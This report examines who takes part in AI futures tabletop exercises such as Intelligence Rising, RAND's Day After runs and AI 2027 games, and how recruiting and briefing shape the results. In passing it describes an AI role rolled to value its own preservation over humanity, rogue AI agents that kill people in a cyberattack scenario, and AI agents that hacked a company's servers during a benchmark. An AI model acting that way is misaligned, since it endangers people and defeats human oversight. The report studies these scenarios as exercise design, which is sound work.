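# Who plays in AI futures exercises, and how the choice of players shapes the result

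## How an AI futures exercise works and where the players come in

An AI futures exercise is a facilitated session in which people act as governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI itself, and make decisions in a fictional but plausible future. Organisers run these exercises to explore how advanced AI might unfold, to train people who may one day have to respond to it, or to introduce newcomers to the subject. Most are tabletop exercises, which are discussions around a table that last a few hours. The format comes from military wargaming, which Prussian officers practised with tables and dice in the 1820s. Its use for AI is recent. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) traces one early example, Intelligence Rising, to a loose role-play among researchers at Oxford and Cambridge in July 2017.

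Much of the case for role-play is that the arrival of superhuman AI has no precedent to study. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) add in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that the outcome depends on how several parties respond to one another, and that nobody can list in advance what each might do. One expert thinking alone loses track of those interactions. In an exercise, a different person plays each party and responds to the others, so the result depends on who those people are.

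### One session, from the dice to the debrief

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described one such session in June 2025 in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. He had joined about a dozen people around a conference table to play the AI 2027 tabletop exercise, which takes its premise from *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, AI systems become good enough at research to speed up their own development, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The forecast has two endings, but the exercise keeps its pace of progress and lets the players decide the ending.

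Adler played the AI. Across from him were the players for the US president and the president's chief of staff, and the man to his left played the entire AI safety community. Adler began by rolling dice for the AI's values, because he and the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. He rolled badly. His AI would put its own preservation above humanity's good if it had to choose, though it was not evil. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months of the forecast, and the AI grew more capable as the rounds went by.

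Other groups now run the exercise too. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance runs the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, whose scenario starts in January 2028, just after a US company has built an AI that works like a remote employee. Players take the roles of the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. A facilitator called "Reality" runs the session and plays the rest of the world.

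Rounds vary between exercises, but the cycle that Avin and colleagues used in their games is a fair guide. Players negotiate, then choose public and private actions, and the facilitator responds with a "world update" that opens the next turn. A government might publicly propose a safety treaty and privately order espionage against the other signatory. In the structured version of Intelligence Rising, all teams commit to their actions before they learn what the others have done, and the facilitator resolves everything at once. If a team keeps an action secret, the facilitator resolves it privately. Each team gets only two policy actions a turn, so it can attend to only a few issues at a time.

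Adjudication means deciding what an action achieves. In rigid adjudication, the adjudicator follows a rulebook. A semi-rigid adjudicator starts from the rulebook's answer but may overrule it, and a free adjudicator relies on professional judgement. "Reality" in Montréal tends to use judgement and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. In a matrix game, which Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame* describes, a player argues why something should happen, the group or the facilitator decides how likely it is, and a die roll may determine whether it happens. A variant of the AI 2027 game built for a Contrary Research retreat uses no dice. Five teams submit their decisions privately, and an AI game master narrates the result.

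The session ends with a debrief. The facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, and players judge how well their characters did and object to rulings they thought were wrong. Avin and colleagues treat the debrief as the main check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) recounts a survey of 16 experts on crisis exercises, who agreed that clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing matter most but did not call realism essential.

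The exercise produces a story. In one early Cambridge run, a facilitator worked with three players, who acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Their story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a mostly contented public living on a universal basic income, and China preparing a small city on Mars. It would have been different with other players.

### Recruiting, casting and briefing

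Organisers make three decisions about their players that accounts of exercises often conflate: who takes part (recruiting), which role each person plays (casting), and what players know about their roles and how faithfully they should play them (briefing).

Adler's session shows that recruiting, casting and briefing players are separate steps. The organisers recruited people with experience in fields such as AI and national security, then cast Adler as the AI, though he could have played the safety community or a company executive. His brief depended partly on the dice, and a luckier roll would have given him the opposite instructions for the same role. Casting also determines how much detail the exercise captures. Two players represented the White House, so a president and an adviser could disagree, while a single player's beliefs stood for the whole safety community, whose members often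 disagree.

There is no standard way to assign roles. In the early games of Avin and colleagues, players usually chose their own, sometimes after talking to the facilitator. The later version for eight players fixed the roles in advance: a president and a defence chief for each of the United States and China, and a chief executive and an AI lab head for each of Alphabet and Tencent. Choosing their own roles probably makes players keener, but it also lets them avoid roles they find uncomfortable or pick one whose views they already share.

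Exercises differ in how they brief players. The Montréal host asks each player to act as their assigned actor realistically would, given its knowledge and incentives. In the "Day After AGI" exercises run by the research organisation RAND, players sit as the heads of US national security agencies during an AI crisis. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, call this "light roleplay": players represent the interests of the post but need not follow them or imitate anyone who has held the post. Under the Montréal brief, players predict what an official would do, while under RAND's they can draw on their own view of what the official should do. A former official could reasonably give different answers in the same role under the two briefs. Avin and colleagues also asked players for some boldness, with about one action in ten being something the player thinks only 10 per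 cent likely.

Changing a player's brief can change the outcome of an exercise even when the player and the seat stay the same. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) ran a crisis between two invented countries, with the same language model playing both leaders, and changed only the written personas. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders were "doves" with orders to avoid war at all costs, in 4 of 20 with one dove and one "hawk", and in 14 of 20 with two hawks. The direction of the result is unsurprising, since the hawks' instructions mentioned starting a war. People may also follow a brief less obediently than a model does.

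A brief cannot replace knowledge, though. Avin and colleagues found that most players had some idea of what a US president wants and can do, but knew much less about the head of an AI lab. Character sheets and a patient facilitator helped, but everyone still got more from the game when players already knew something about AI and the settings in which people make decisions about it.

### What the players supply

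In chess, the rules define every legal move, so a stronger player can find better moves but not new kinds of move. Hogan and Brennen call such games quantitative and contrast them with qualitative games, in which players say what they would do and can try anything possible in real life. AI futures exercises are mostly qualitative, so the players come up with the options as well as choosing among them. If no player knows that a government can nationalise a company, no government in that run will do it. The organisers may then note that nationalisation "did not come up", which could easily be mistaken for a finding about the future when it reflects what a dozen players knew.

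Designers have long known that closing this gap with rules limits what players can do. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, complained that nobody could replicate free-form games, and that rigid ones shut out any alternative their designers had not written in. *Wargames as Data* (2023) asks whether players in cyber wargames who pick from a menu behave like those who answer freely, and the question applies equally to AI futures exercises. In Intelligence Rising, teams choose their research from a fixed tree of technologies, but their policy actions are open. Even so, Avin and colleagues saw some players work around the research system by proposing products and founding organisations that the designers had not provided.

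Other parts of an exercise besides the players also shape what happens. *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), from the US naval research centre CNA, lists participants as one of ten elements of a game, alongside others such as the scenario, the rules and the underlying models, and treats each as a possible source of failure. The facilitator has particularly strong influence. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar whom Epstein cites, calls the adjudicator the dominant player, because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality everyone else sees. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators of Intelligence Rising differed over important questions, such as how to resolve the nationalisation of a company or how safe an advanced AI system had turned out to be.

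Epstein measured how much rulings vary when the players' actions stay the same. He took 378 actions from nine games of an exercise based on events of July 2026, when AI agents working through a benchmark from OpenAI hacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The players' moves were scripted and the die rolls stayed the same, so only the referee varied. When an AI judge adjusted a number from the rulebook, running the same judge again changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes. When it set the odds without a rulebook number, a second run changed 14 to 16 per cent. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. Those reversals could still matter in a live exercise, since one reversed action in the first round can change what everybody does in the second.

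Epstein's judges were AI systems, so his percentages don't apply directly to a human facilitator, but they do matter for interpreting a single run. If Adler's game had ended in catastrophe, the cause might have been the president's decisions, a ruling by the facilitator or the opening roll for the AI's values. Only repeated runs that change one of these at a time could separate their effects.

### Different purposes need different players

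Who should play depends on what the exercise is for. Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, said on the podcast The Risk Calculus that she starts by asking whether the organisers want to get information from the players or give it to them. She sorts the games that gather information by whether they aim to understand a problem or to try solutions, and by whether the findings are for people close to the game or must persuade outsiders.

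| | For people close to the game | To persuade people who were not there |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the problem | System exploration | Alternative conditions |
| Try out solutions | Innovation | Evaluation |

Bartels's scheme concerns games, but requirements for players follow from it fairly directly.

System exploration maps a problem whose parts nobody fully understands. Its data is the players' understanding, so it needs people who know different parts of the problem and are likely to disagree about how those parts fit together. The rules are loose so that players can voice these disagreements. RAND's AI exercises are of this type. Smith and colleagues wanted a broad range of participants because the effects of advanced AI are so uncertain, and they kept the exercise to two hours with no preparation so that they could repeat it with different groups. Players from a single profession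 can have an excellent discussion, but they will map only the part of the problem they already know.

In an alternative-conditions game, as in an A/B test, organisers change one feature of the situation and see whether decisions change with it. The groups playing each version need to be alike. If cabinet officials play the version with an AI treaty and graduate students play the version without one, nobody can tell whether the treaty or the players caused a difference in decisions. Organisers therefore need many players from one pool, assigned to the versions at random, which is difficult with very senior players because there are few of them.

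Innovation games are a kind of brainstorming under pressure, meant to produce new options. Their players need to know enough to propose something workable, without being too attached to current policy. The players' seniority may matter less than persistence in running the games. In the US Naval War College's games between the world wars, which shaped the tactics of the Pacific war, the players were officers studying at the college. Bartels attributes the games' success to years of repetition with varied scenarios and rules, under a permanent staff who carried the lessons from one class to the next.

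An evaluation game tests an existing plan. It needs the people who would have to carry out the plan, since they know where it will run into problems, and capable opponents who want it to fail. The people who wrote the plan make poor opponents. According to Bartels, such a game can expose bad consequences that nobody anticipated, but it cannot show that the plan will work.

In a training exercise, the players are the ones meant to learn, so the right players are simply the people who will have to do the job. The Australian National AI Centre's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) has an organisation's own staff work through an AI failure and find the gaps in their policies. They need no technical knowledge, and the centre's companion page, *Test your scenario*, recommends a mix of roles. Sending a more expert substitute would improve the discussion, but the person who has to do the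 job would miss the training.

If the aim is to raise awareness, the players should be the people whose minds the organisers hope to change. That may mean a general audience or a professional one, such as the Washington policy symposium alongside which the Institute for Security and Technology ran an AI crisis simulation in April 2025. If the aim is to change policy, far fewer people are suitable. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *ENABLING CHANGE* (2022) quotes researchers on games of this sort: "Students will not change laws, and interns will not change corporate strategies." Newcomers are the players most at risk of learning something false. Bartels warns that role-play can deeply reinforce a wrong lesson, and advises correcting it afterwards. Avin and colleagues' game assumes fairly rapid AI progress, so they pointed out that bias in every debrief.

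Many AI exercises serve two of these purposes at once. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and most of its runs have been for groups that booked a session for their own members. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues also drew strategic lessons for policymakers from 43 runs, using the choices of players who had come to learn about AI futures as evidence about those futures.

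## Who has actually played

### The 43 games of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list each of the 43 runs behind those lessons, with its date, its location, the kind of group that played and whether the group paid. The runs took place from September 2020 to July 2024. Five were at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has long counted advanced AI among the gravest dangers. The players in those five did not know each other beforehand. In the other 38, an existing group arranged for its own members to play.

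| Who played | Games | Paid games |
|---|---|---|
| University courses | 7 | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 | 4 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 | 4 |
| Student groups | 6 | 3 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 | 1 |
| AI companies | 4 | 2 |
| Academic groups | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |
| Insurance companies | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 22 |

Half of the 38 group bookings came from university courses, training courses and student groups. AI companies, whose chief executives are characters in the game, made only four.

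The payment figures in the table come from the paper's appendix. The paper's text lists 22 paid and 17 unpaid games among the group bookings, a total of 39, but there were only 38. The extra one seems to be a US conference game in March 2023, which the appendix lists as paid although the text describes all the conference games as unpaid.

CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page about the game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, names its intended audiences as government and corporate policy teams and students of AI and technology governance. Students did play, but the list of games has a category for insurers and none for governments. Officials may have played in one of the three "other" games or joined a think tank's session, and the list omits games that used a newer version with a "policy tree", introduced in 2023. Even so, the advice to policymakers drawn from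 these games probably rests mostly on choices by people who had never made policy.

Counting games rather than players also understates the conferences' share. A conference game had between 20 and 60 players, while the others usually had 8 to 12. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no total, but if the conference games averaged 40 players and the rest averaged 10, there were about 580 seats, a third of them at effective altruism conferences. Using the extremes of those ranges, the share could be anywhere between a fifth and a half.

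In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or AI governance. In another 15, more than half were training to join those fields, and in 14 more, at least a couple of players were working or training in them. The paper concludes that at least 39 games included some players with expert knowledge. That is generous, because a game counts even if it had only two such players and both were still in training. The facilitators completed their record form for only 17 of the games, which may be why the paper gives these figures as minimums.

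The facilitators noticed that later players arrived knowing more about AI risk. ChatGPT came out about halfway through the period, so players in 2020 and 2024 brought different knowledge to the game even when both groups came from, say, a British student society.

Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight were fully online. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that their players tended to cluster in "younger, more educated, more affluent audiences in Europe and North America". They publish no ages, degrees or incomes, so this is their impression, though the list of bookings makes it plausible. They describe themselves as a similarly narrow group, since the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation and have recruited new facilitators through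 their professional networks. The facilitator, who rules on the players' actions, therefore often came from the same circles as the players.

### Four National Security Councils

RAND's exercises draw on a different pool, people in and around the US government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the players by seniority and type of employer for four runs held over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. The players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which works out what to recommend to the president. A principal is someone at the top of an agency who makes its decisions rather than advising on them.

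| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

About a third of the 50 players came from government, but the share varied widely between the four runs. It was 14, 23 and 8 per cent in runs 1, 2 and 3, while run 4 consisted entirely of current and former officials. The council in run 3 had nine junior analysts, two senior analysts and one person from government, who was not a principal. All four groups held the same offices and faced nearly the same crisis, but a former deputy secretary in run 4 would bring very different experience to it than a junior analyst in run 3.

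The table combines current and former officials, so it doesn't show how many players were serving when they played. Smith and colleagues say that most of the serving officials were civil servants, with several from the military. They say the former officials included deputy secretaries and other political appointees from more than one administration. These former officials generally had at least five years' experience in senior decision-making and policy roles.

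The RAND report's prose is also hard to match to its table. According to the prose, two of the four groups included principals in roles they knew at first hand, and two mixed former principals, RAND analysts and people from other research organisations. The table lists principals in every run except run 3, which junior analysts dominated, so the two accounts conflict if these are separate pairs. They are consistent if one group belongs to both pairs and the principals in another played unfamiliar roles, but then the prose does not describe run 3.

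All four groups wanted to know who was behind the attack and to shut down infected robots, vehicles and control systems. Because the groups were so different, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among four groups of analysts would be. RAND prompted some of it, though, by inviting every group to consider who was responsible. Other findings arose in only some runs. Two groups chose to discuss how the public would react, for example, but Smith and colleagues do not say which two. If one was the all-government group, that might reflect officials' experience of answering to the public, or the small changes that RAND made to the scenario between runs.

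### Officials, companies and mixed rooms

Robot Insurgency is a small part of RAND's programme. Around October 2025, when RAND published its first results, Rich Girven, who works on the programme, reported 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of participation. At two hours a session, that is about 700 seats, or 13 per run, but fewer than 700 people if anyone played more than once. The four Robot Insurgency runs filled about one in fourteen of those seats.

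The first results came from another scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In each of six runs, China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months (roughly, AI that can match people at any intellectual task). Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety would give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The balance of recommendations therefore depends partly on how many of each kind of player RAND invited.

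Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, count 119 players in ten runs of an exercise about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The runs averaged about 12 players, similar to Robot Insurgency. They describe the players as senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts, but that description doesn't show what share were officials. Robot Insurgency also included officials and analysts, and its groups ranged from almost no officials to only officials.

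Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) presents another RAND exercise, in which players took roles as business and civil society leaders. These roles don't show who the players were, since an analyst can play a chief executive as readily as the Treasury secretary.

RAND's European branch used a more uniform group of players. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per session. The officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government has publicly backed and funded. One recurring problem was that ministers had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. The players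 all came from government, so their comments about the developer reflected a ministry's view of it.

Government and industry took part together in a four-hour exercise that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, the players were more than 50 AI experts from the US government, international government offices and private companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. A CISA official told Axios that the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact in the private sector when an AI incident happens, and helped companies do the same for the government, a purpose that substitutes would have defeated. However, the exercise dealt with "threats we are seeing now", so its guest list is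 more useful as a model for incident response than for imagining superhuman AI.

The US Army chose a similar mix for its "AI Table Top Exercise 2.0", set during a cyber war in 2027. Breaking Defense reported that executives from 14 technology companies took part along with US Cyber Command. In Canada, a full-day exercise in spring 2025 brought together people from government, academia and business. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and Cabinet, and published the results as *AI National Security Scenarios*. Having the Privy Council Office as co-host may have helped with recruitment, since civil servants can more easily justify a day away from work when the centre of government invites them.

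### How recruiting fills the room

Organisers rarely set out to gather a room of similar people. The way they recruit usually does it for them.

Groups found Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, when someone who had played it or heard about it from a friend suggested it to their own course or office. After Gruetzemacher and colleagues moved the game online in 2020, they could have run it for a group almost anywhere. But their groups still came largely from circles already interested in AI strategy and AI risk, and most came from a handful of countries, because people still had to hear about the game from someone.

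Because groups booked the games, insurers played with insurers and students with students. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players' knowledge of AI varied mostly between games, though also within them. Taken together, the 43 games therefore look more diverse than most of them were individually, as do the four RAND runs when their players are combined.

Payment also affected who played, though perhaps less than one might expect, since almost half of the games were free and facilitators often donated their time even when the client paid. Clients paid for 11 of the 28 games before 2023, but for 11 of the 15 from January 2023 onwards. All seven university courses paid and none of the three academic groups did, which suggests that a teaching budget helps. A group that pays has also usually decided beforehand that AI futures are worth several hours of its members' time, so the game reaches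 people who already think the subject matters, even though it is partly meant to raise awareness.

To find officials for RAND's Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues first looked for people whose current or last post dealt substantially with AI policy, then added agencies with major national security duties that advanced AI might affect. They invited people from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence community. They then expanded the list through recommendations from people they had already invited, through policymakers who had worked on AI and shown an interest in it, and through suggestions from RAND's AI policy experts.

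Starting from offices has an advantage over word of mouth because it can reach an official whom nobody at RAND knows. The later steps lose some of that advantage because they rely on referrals, and people recommend people they know, who often share their employer, training and opinions. Researchers call this snowball sampling and use it when no list of the relevant population exists. RAND had good reasons to rely on it, since there is no list of the people who would handle an AI crisis, and a colleague's recommendation may be what gets a busy official to reply. But referral gives well-connected people several chances of an invitation and isolated people none.

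Only the step that added national security agencies was likely to reach someone with no particular interest in AI. Smith and colleagues deliberately mixed technical experts with nontechnical policymakers, but the policymakers were people "who were nonetheless interested in AI". The real Principals Committee has no such requirement, so a Treasury secretary who had never thought about AI would still have a seat.

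Scheduling probably explains much of the rest. The exercise needs at least ten players, and RAND chose dates when it was confident of getting ten from a range of professional backgrounds. It does not appear to have fixed how many should come from government. When few officials were free, RAND could fill the remaining places with analysts, of whom it has plenty. That would account for run 3, though Smith and colleagues give no explanation.

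Some organisers let anyone sign up. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance offers tickets to its AI 2027 session on a public events page, whereas the organisers of Adler's session recruited people with relevant experience. With open sign-up, players select themselves, and someone who chooses to spend several hours acting out an AI takeoff at an AI safety group's event was probably already interested in the subject.

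### Who is missing

Both Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise have seats for China, but these records show few, if any, Chinese players. None of the 35 Intelligence Rising games with a known location took place in China, and the facilitators describe their players as mostly American and European. So when Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that "China" tended to take AI safety seriously, they are largely describing how Americans and Europeans played the role. The only game they list in Asia was in Singapore, and they list none in Africa or Latin America. They recommend running games in other parts of the world because public and expert opinion about AI differs between countries.

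The roster in Robot Insurgency has no category for people from AI companies, or for those who run power grids, water systems or fleets of autonomous vehicles. RAND looked for its outside analysts in academia and think tanks. Yet the players concluded that the government would need help from AI companies to analyse the rogue agents, and from manufacturers and operators to shut machines down. They were unsure how either would work. An engineer from a robotics company might have been able to tell them whether a remote shutdown was possible at all.

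The public is also absent, except as a role for other players. In the Robot Insurgency runs that discussed public opinion, officials and analysts guessed whether people would panic and whether they might act against the AI themselves. Intelligence Rising's facilitators say that older people, poorer people and those with less education are especially scarce in their game. A person who fears losing a job to AI might disagree with the usual players about what a government could get away with in the months after a crisis.

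People who consider superhuman AI a fantasy probably seldom take part either, because organisers recruit by word of mouth among people worried about AI or look for policymakers interested in it. Such sceptics hold power in governments and companies, and some of them would be involved in handling a real crisis.

Few of the recorded players are people whose decisions these games simulate. Seven of the 50 Robot Insurgency players were current or former principals, and in Europe officials took the place of ministers. Intelligence Rising was played at four AI companies, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say whether any chief executive attended.

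## Getting senior people to take part

The organisers discussed so far say who came to their exercises, but not who declined or why, so the evidence about what keeps senior people away is mostly indirect. It comes from the concessions organisers make to attract them, and from games of the 1950s and 1960s, whose directors wrote quite openly about how hard it was to get senior people to take part.

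### Time

By 1959 RAND's Social Science Division had spent five years developing role-plays of foreign crises, which *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) called "political gaming". The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) borrowed the method and tried to make it short and cheap enough for eminent people to take part. In September 1960 it brought 14 players, mostly men distinguished in diplomacy or scholarship, to a house in Dedham, Massachusetts. They played the American and Soviet governments during a revolt in a pro-Western country.

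Bloomfield, who directed the 1960 game, reports in *The Political Exercise* (1961) that MIT had concluded from its first game that five days would be ideal. The 1960 players thought that far too long, and almost all agreed that three days plus part of a fourth was the limit for people of their standing. Bloomfield would have liked them to write strategic plans in advance, but they were too busy. He therefore withheld the details of the crisis until the first morning, reasoning that a real crisis would surprise them too.

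The teams never produced plans as detailed as the game needed, which Bloomfield called perhaps its most significant difficulty. The game also had time for only four rounds of moves, and the teams took about two to respond to anything new. Both sides avoided the military confrontation the game was meant to study, so the umpires moved the story forward 30 days overnight and gave both teams a much worse position. Bloomfield suspected the crisis would have developed without this push in a longer game. He partly blamed his own schedule, since evening sessions would have made room for six or seven rounds.

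RAND's Day After exercises take only two hours and require no preparation, and the date is chosen to suit at least ten players. Smith and colleagues fit two turns into that time and remove most of the work that Bloomfield wanted from his players. An expert briefs the players at the start of each turn, and they discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have already drawn up. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise much like today's, so players have few new facts to learn.

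Old evidence supports setting exercises close to the present. In *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965), a fifth of the former players questioned complained that scenarios set several years ahead were hard to grasp. Players tended to fall back on what they knew of their own time. But a near-future setting leaves out worlds in which AI has already transformed the economy or the armed forces, and officials may be least prepared for those.

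The short format lets RAND hold far more sessions. MIT held nine games between 1958 and 1964, whereas Girven counted 52 runs in about a year. The 14 players in the 1960 game were each on duty for roughly 30 hours, or about 420 player-hours in total. An average Robot Insurgency run used 25 player-hours, so RAND could hold about 17 runs with the player-hours MIT used for one game.

Short sessions limit how deeply players can explore a problem. If 12 or 13 players shared a two-hour session equally, each would have at most ten minutes to speak, even without a briefing. For example, Smith and colleagues found that players who wanted to protect the most vulnerable infrastructure didn't know what it was, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors and asked for more detail. Two groups discussed whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous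 machines, and neither reached agreement. The sessions still served RAND's purpose, which was to find gaps of this kind. They produced a list of plans that someone ought to write, and players might have drafted one of them in a longer exercise.

Two turns also give players little chance to affect events. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the rogue agents appear in the second whatever the players recommended in the first. The session ends before anyone sees the consequences of the second set of recommendations. In MIT's game, each new situation followed from what both teams had just done. RAND's approach makes its runs easier to compare, but it gives up much of the interaction between parties that makes role-play attractive for studying AI.

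Intelligence Rising has kept that interaction, so its games are long. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that a full game takes four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. His team had worked hard on a still shorter version, but "it just doesn't work". Playing online saves travel, but he found that online players tended to lose interest or start answering email. He wanted to reach a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration, who are unlikely to have a free afternoon. The team also has a free-form version for AI researchers and high-level decision-makers, which CSER lists alongside the educational board game. Free-form play presumably spares busy people from learning rules, though it makes runs harder to compare.

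Organisers can also hold exercises where senior people are already gathering. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a simulation held alongside a Washington symposium that had already drawn people from government, industry and think tanks. This saved the players a separate trip, but the organisers had to choose players from whoever came to the symposium.

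### Secrecy and being quoted

An official cannot discuss classified information in a room with academics. RAND's mixed groups must therefore have kept to unclassified material, and the scenario supplied a fictional intelligence assessment so that nobody had to draw on a real one. Players in all four Robot Insurgency runs doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of infected machines, but a player who knew of a secret way to do it would have had to keep quiet. The finding is better read as a gap in what officials can talk about, since the government may or may not have the ability.

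Even when no secrets are involved, a serving official may worry that an answer in a game will sound like policy. RAND's "light roleplay" offers some protection, because a player's answer need not match what the real office plans.

Non-attribution, or reporting what people said without saying who said it, protects players more. Smith and colleagues publish the players' seniority and the departments they invited, but no names, and they credit almost every view to "participants". Shamir and colleagues summarise the issues that dominated discussion across their German, Dutch and French sessions together. That protects the officials, but it hides differences between their governments. In the scenario, acting against the AI developer meant admitting that the state had backed the wrong company. It would be useful to know whether one country's officials were slower to act than another's.

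In 1961 Bloomfield went further and named neither the players nor the country whose revolt they had spent three days on, although a specialist just back from the region had helped to write the problem. Readers could learn how to run such a game but had no way to judge whether its experts had understood the crisis.

Two games for American legislators differed in how open they were. In 2023, members of the House select committee on China played out a war over Taiwan one evening in a Capitol Hill committee room. The Associated Press watched them play, and The Independent carried its account. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game on AI-enabled cyberattacks for members of that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee. CSIS's event notice, *Opening Remarks* (2026), offered a webcast of half an hour of opening statements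 but described the game itself as "private and closed-door".

Players in the 2026 game had to respond to attacks on US infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis set in summer 2027. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that both members of Congress and congressional staff took part. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group played the US side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. With an AI opponent, the organizers did not have to find a China specialist willing to play against members of Congress.

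The legislators were willing to be quoted about the game afterwards. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), Representative McCaul called it "an important exercise for our Committees" and argued for a decisive American lead in AI. Organisers often print comments like this, which help recruit the next group, but they are weak evidence about the game because politicians choose what to say afterwards and may have played quite differently.

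### Being seen to play badly

Senior people also have reputations to protect, and a game can show their own policy failing in front of colleagues. This happened in 1964, when members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Security Council and the State Department, along with the director of the CIA, took part in two games about Vietnam. A speaker at the Hoover Institution said that players this senior are very rare in war games, and described the result of the first game as "somewhat calamitous". That game pointed to a war lasting years that would draw more than 500,000 American soldiers into Southeast Asia, and some of the players were helping to make the policy that later led to such a war.

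None of the organisers discussed here reports that anyone declined an invitation for fear of looking foolish, but people tend not to give that reason in writing. The format gives players some protection against looking foolish. Bloomfield (1959) pointed out in *Political Gaming* that a political game, unlike a traditional war game, does not usually end with a winner and a loser. RAND's exercises have no opposing team.

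The debrief is harder to make comfortable. At the end of the second turn, RAND asks players to evaluate their first-turn decisions in front of the others. Bloomfield found that players in MIT's closing session needed to recover from a "sometimes traumatic experience" as well as analyse it. Many suggested that each team should talk privately first. He saw the appeal, but worried that the teams would smooth over their disagreements before anyone else heard them.

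People who do come seem to value the experience. Barringer and Whaley surveyed MIT's 148 senior players, and of the 82 who replied, almost two thirds described their involvement as intense or extreme. Players from the State Department rated gaming most highly for policy planning, those from the Defense Department for teaching and training, and those from independent agencies such as the CIA for research. Invitations should perhaps promise different things to diplomats and intelligence analysts. But everyone in the survey had already agreed to play at least once, so it cannot show what would have persuaded the people who refused.

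### Who comes instead

Former officials are the most common substitute for serving ones. They have more control over their schedules, and what they say does not commit a government. The State Department had its own office for crisis games from 1986 to 2006. In a 2023 letter in The Foreign Service Journal, the man who led it called former ambassadors and retired military and intelligence leaders "perhaps the most valuable" of the outside players.

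Former officials can also take part in large numbers. A forum post, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, quotes the organisers of five exercises on what might follow if Donald Trump won the 2024 election. The 175 participants included retired generals and former governors, cabinet members, state attorneys general and members of Congress. No AI exercise described so far has included as many former senior officials.

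Former officials lack current knowledge, and knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Someone who left government in early 2021 may have handled several real crises, but none involved the AI systems or policies that have appeared since ChatGPT. That person can probably still predict how a president's advisers will argue, but the exercise needs someone who served more recently to say which agency can now test a dangerous model.

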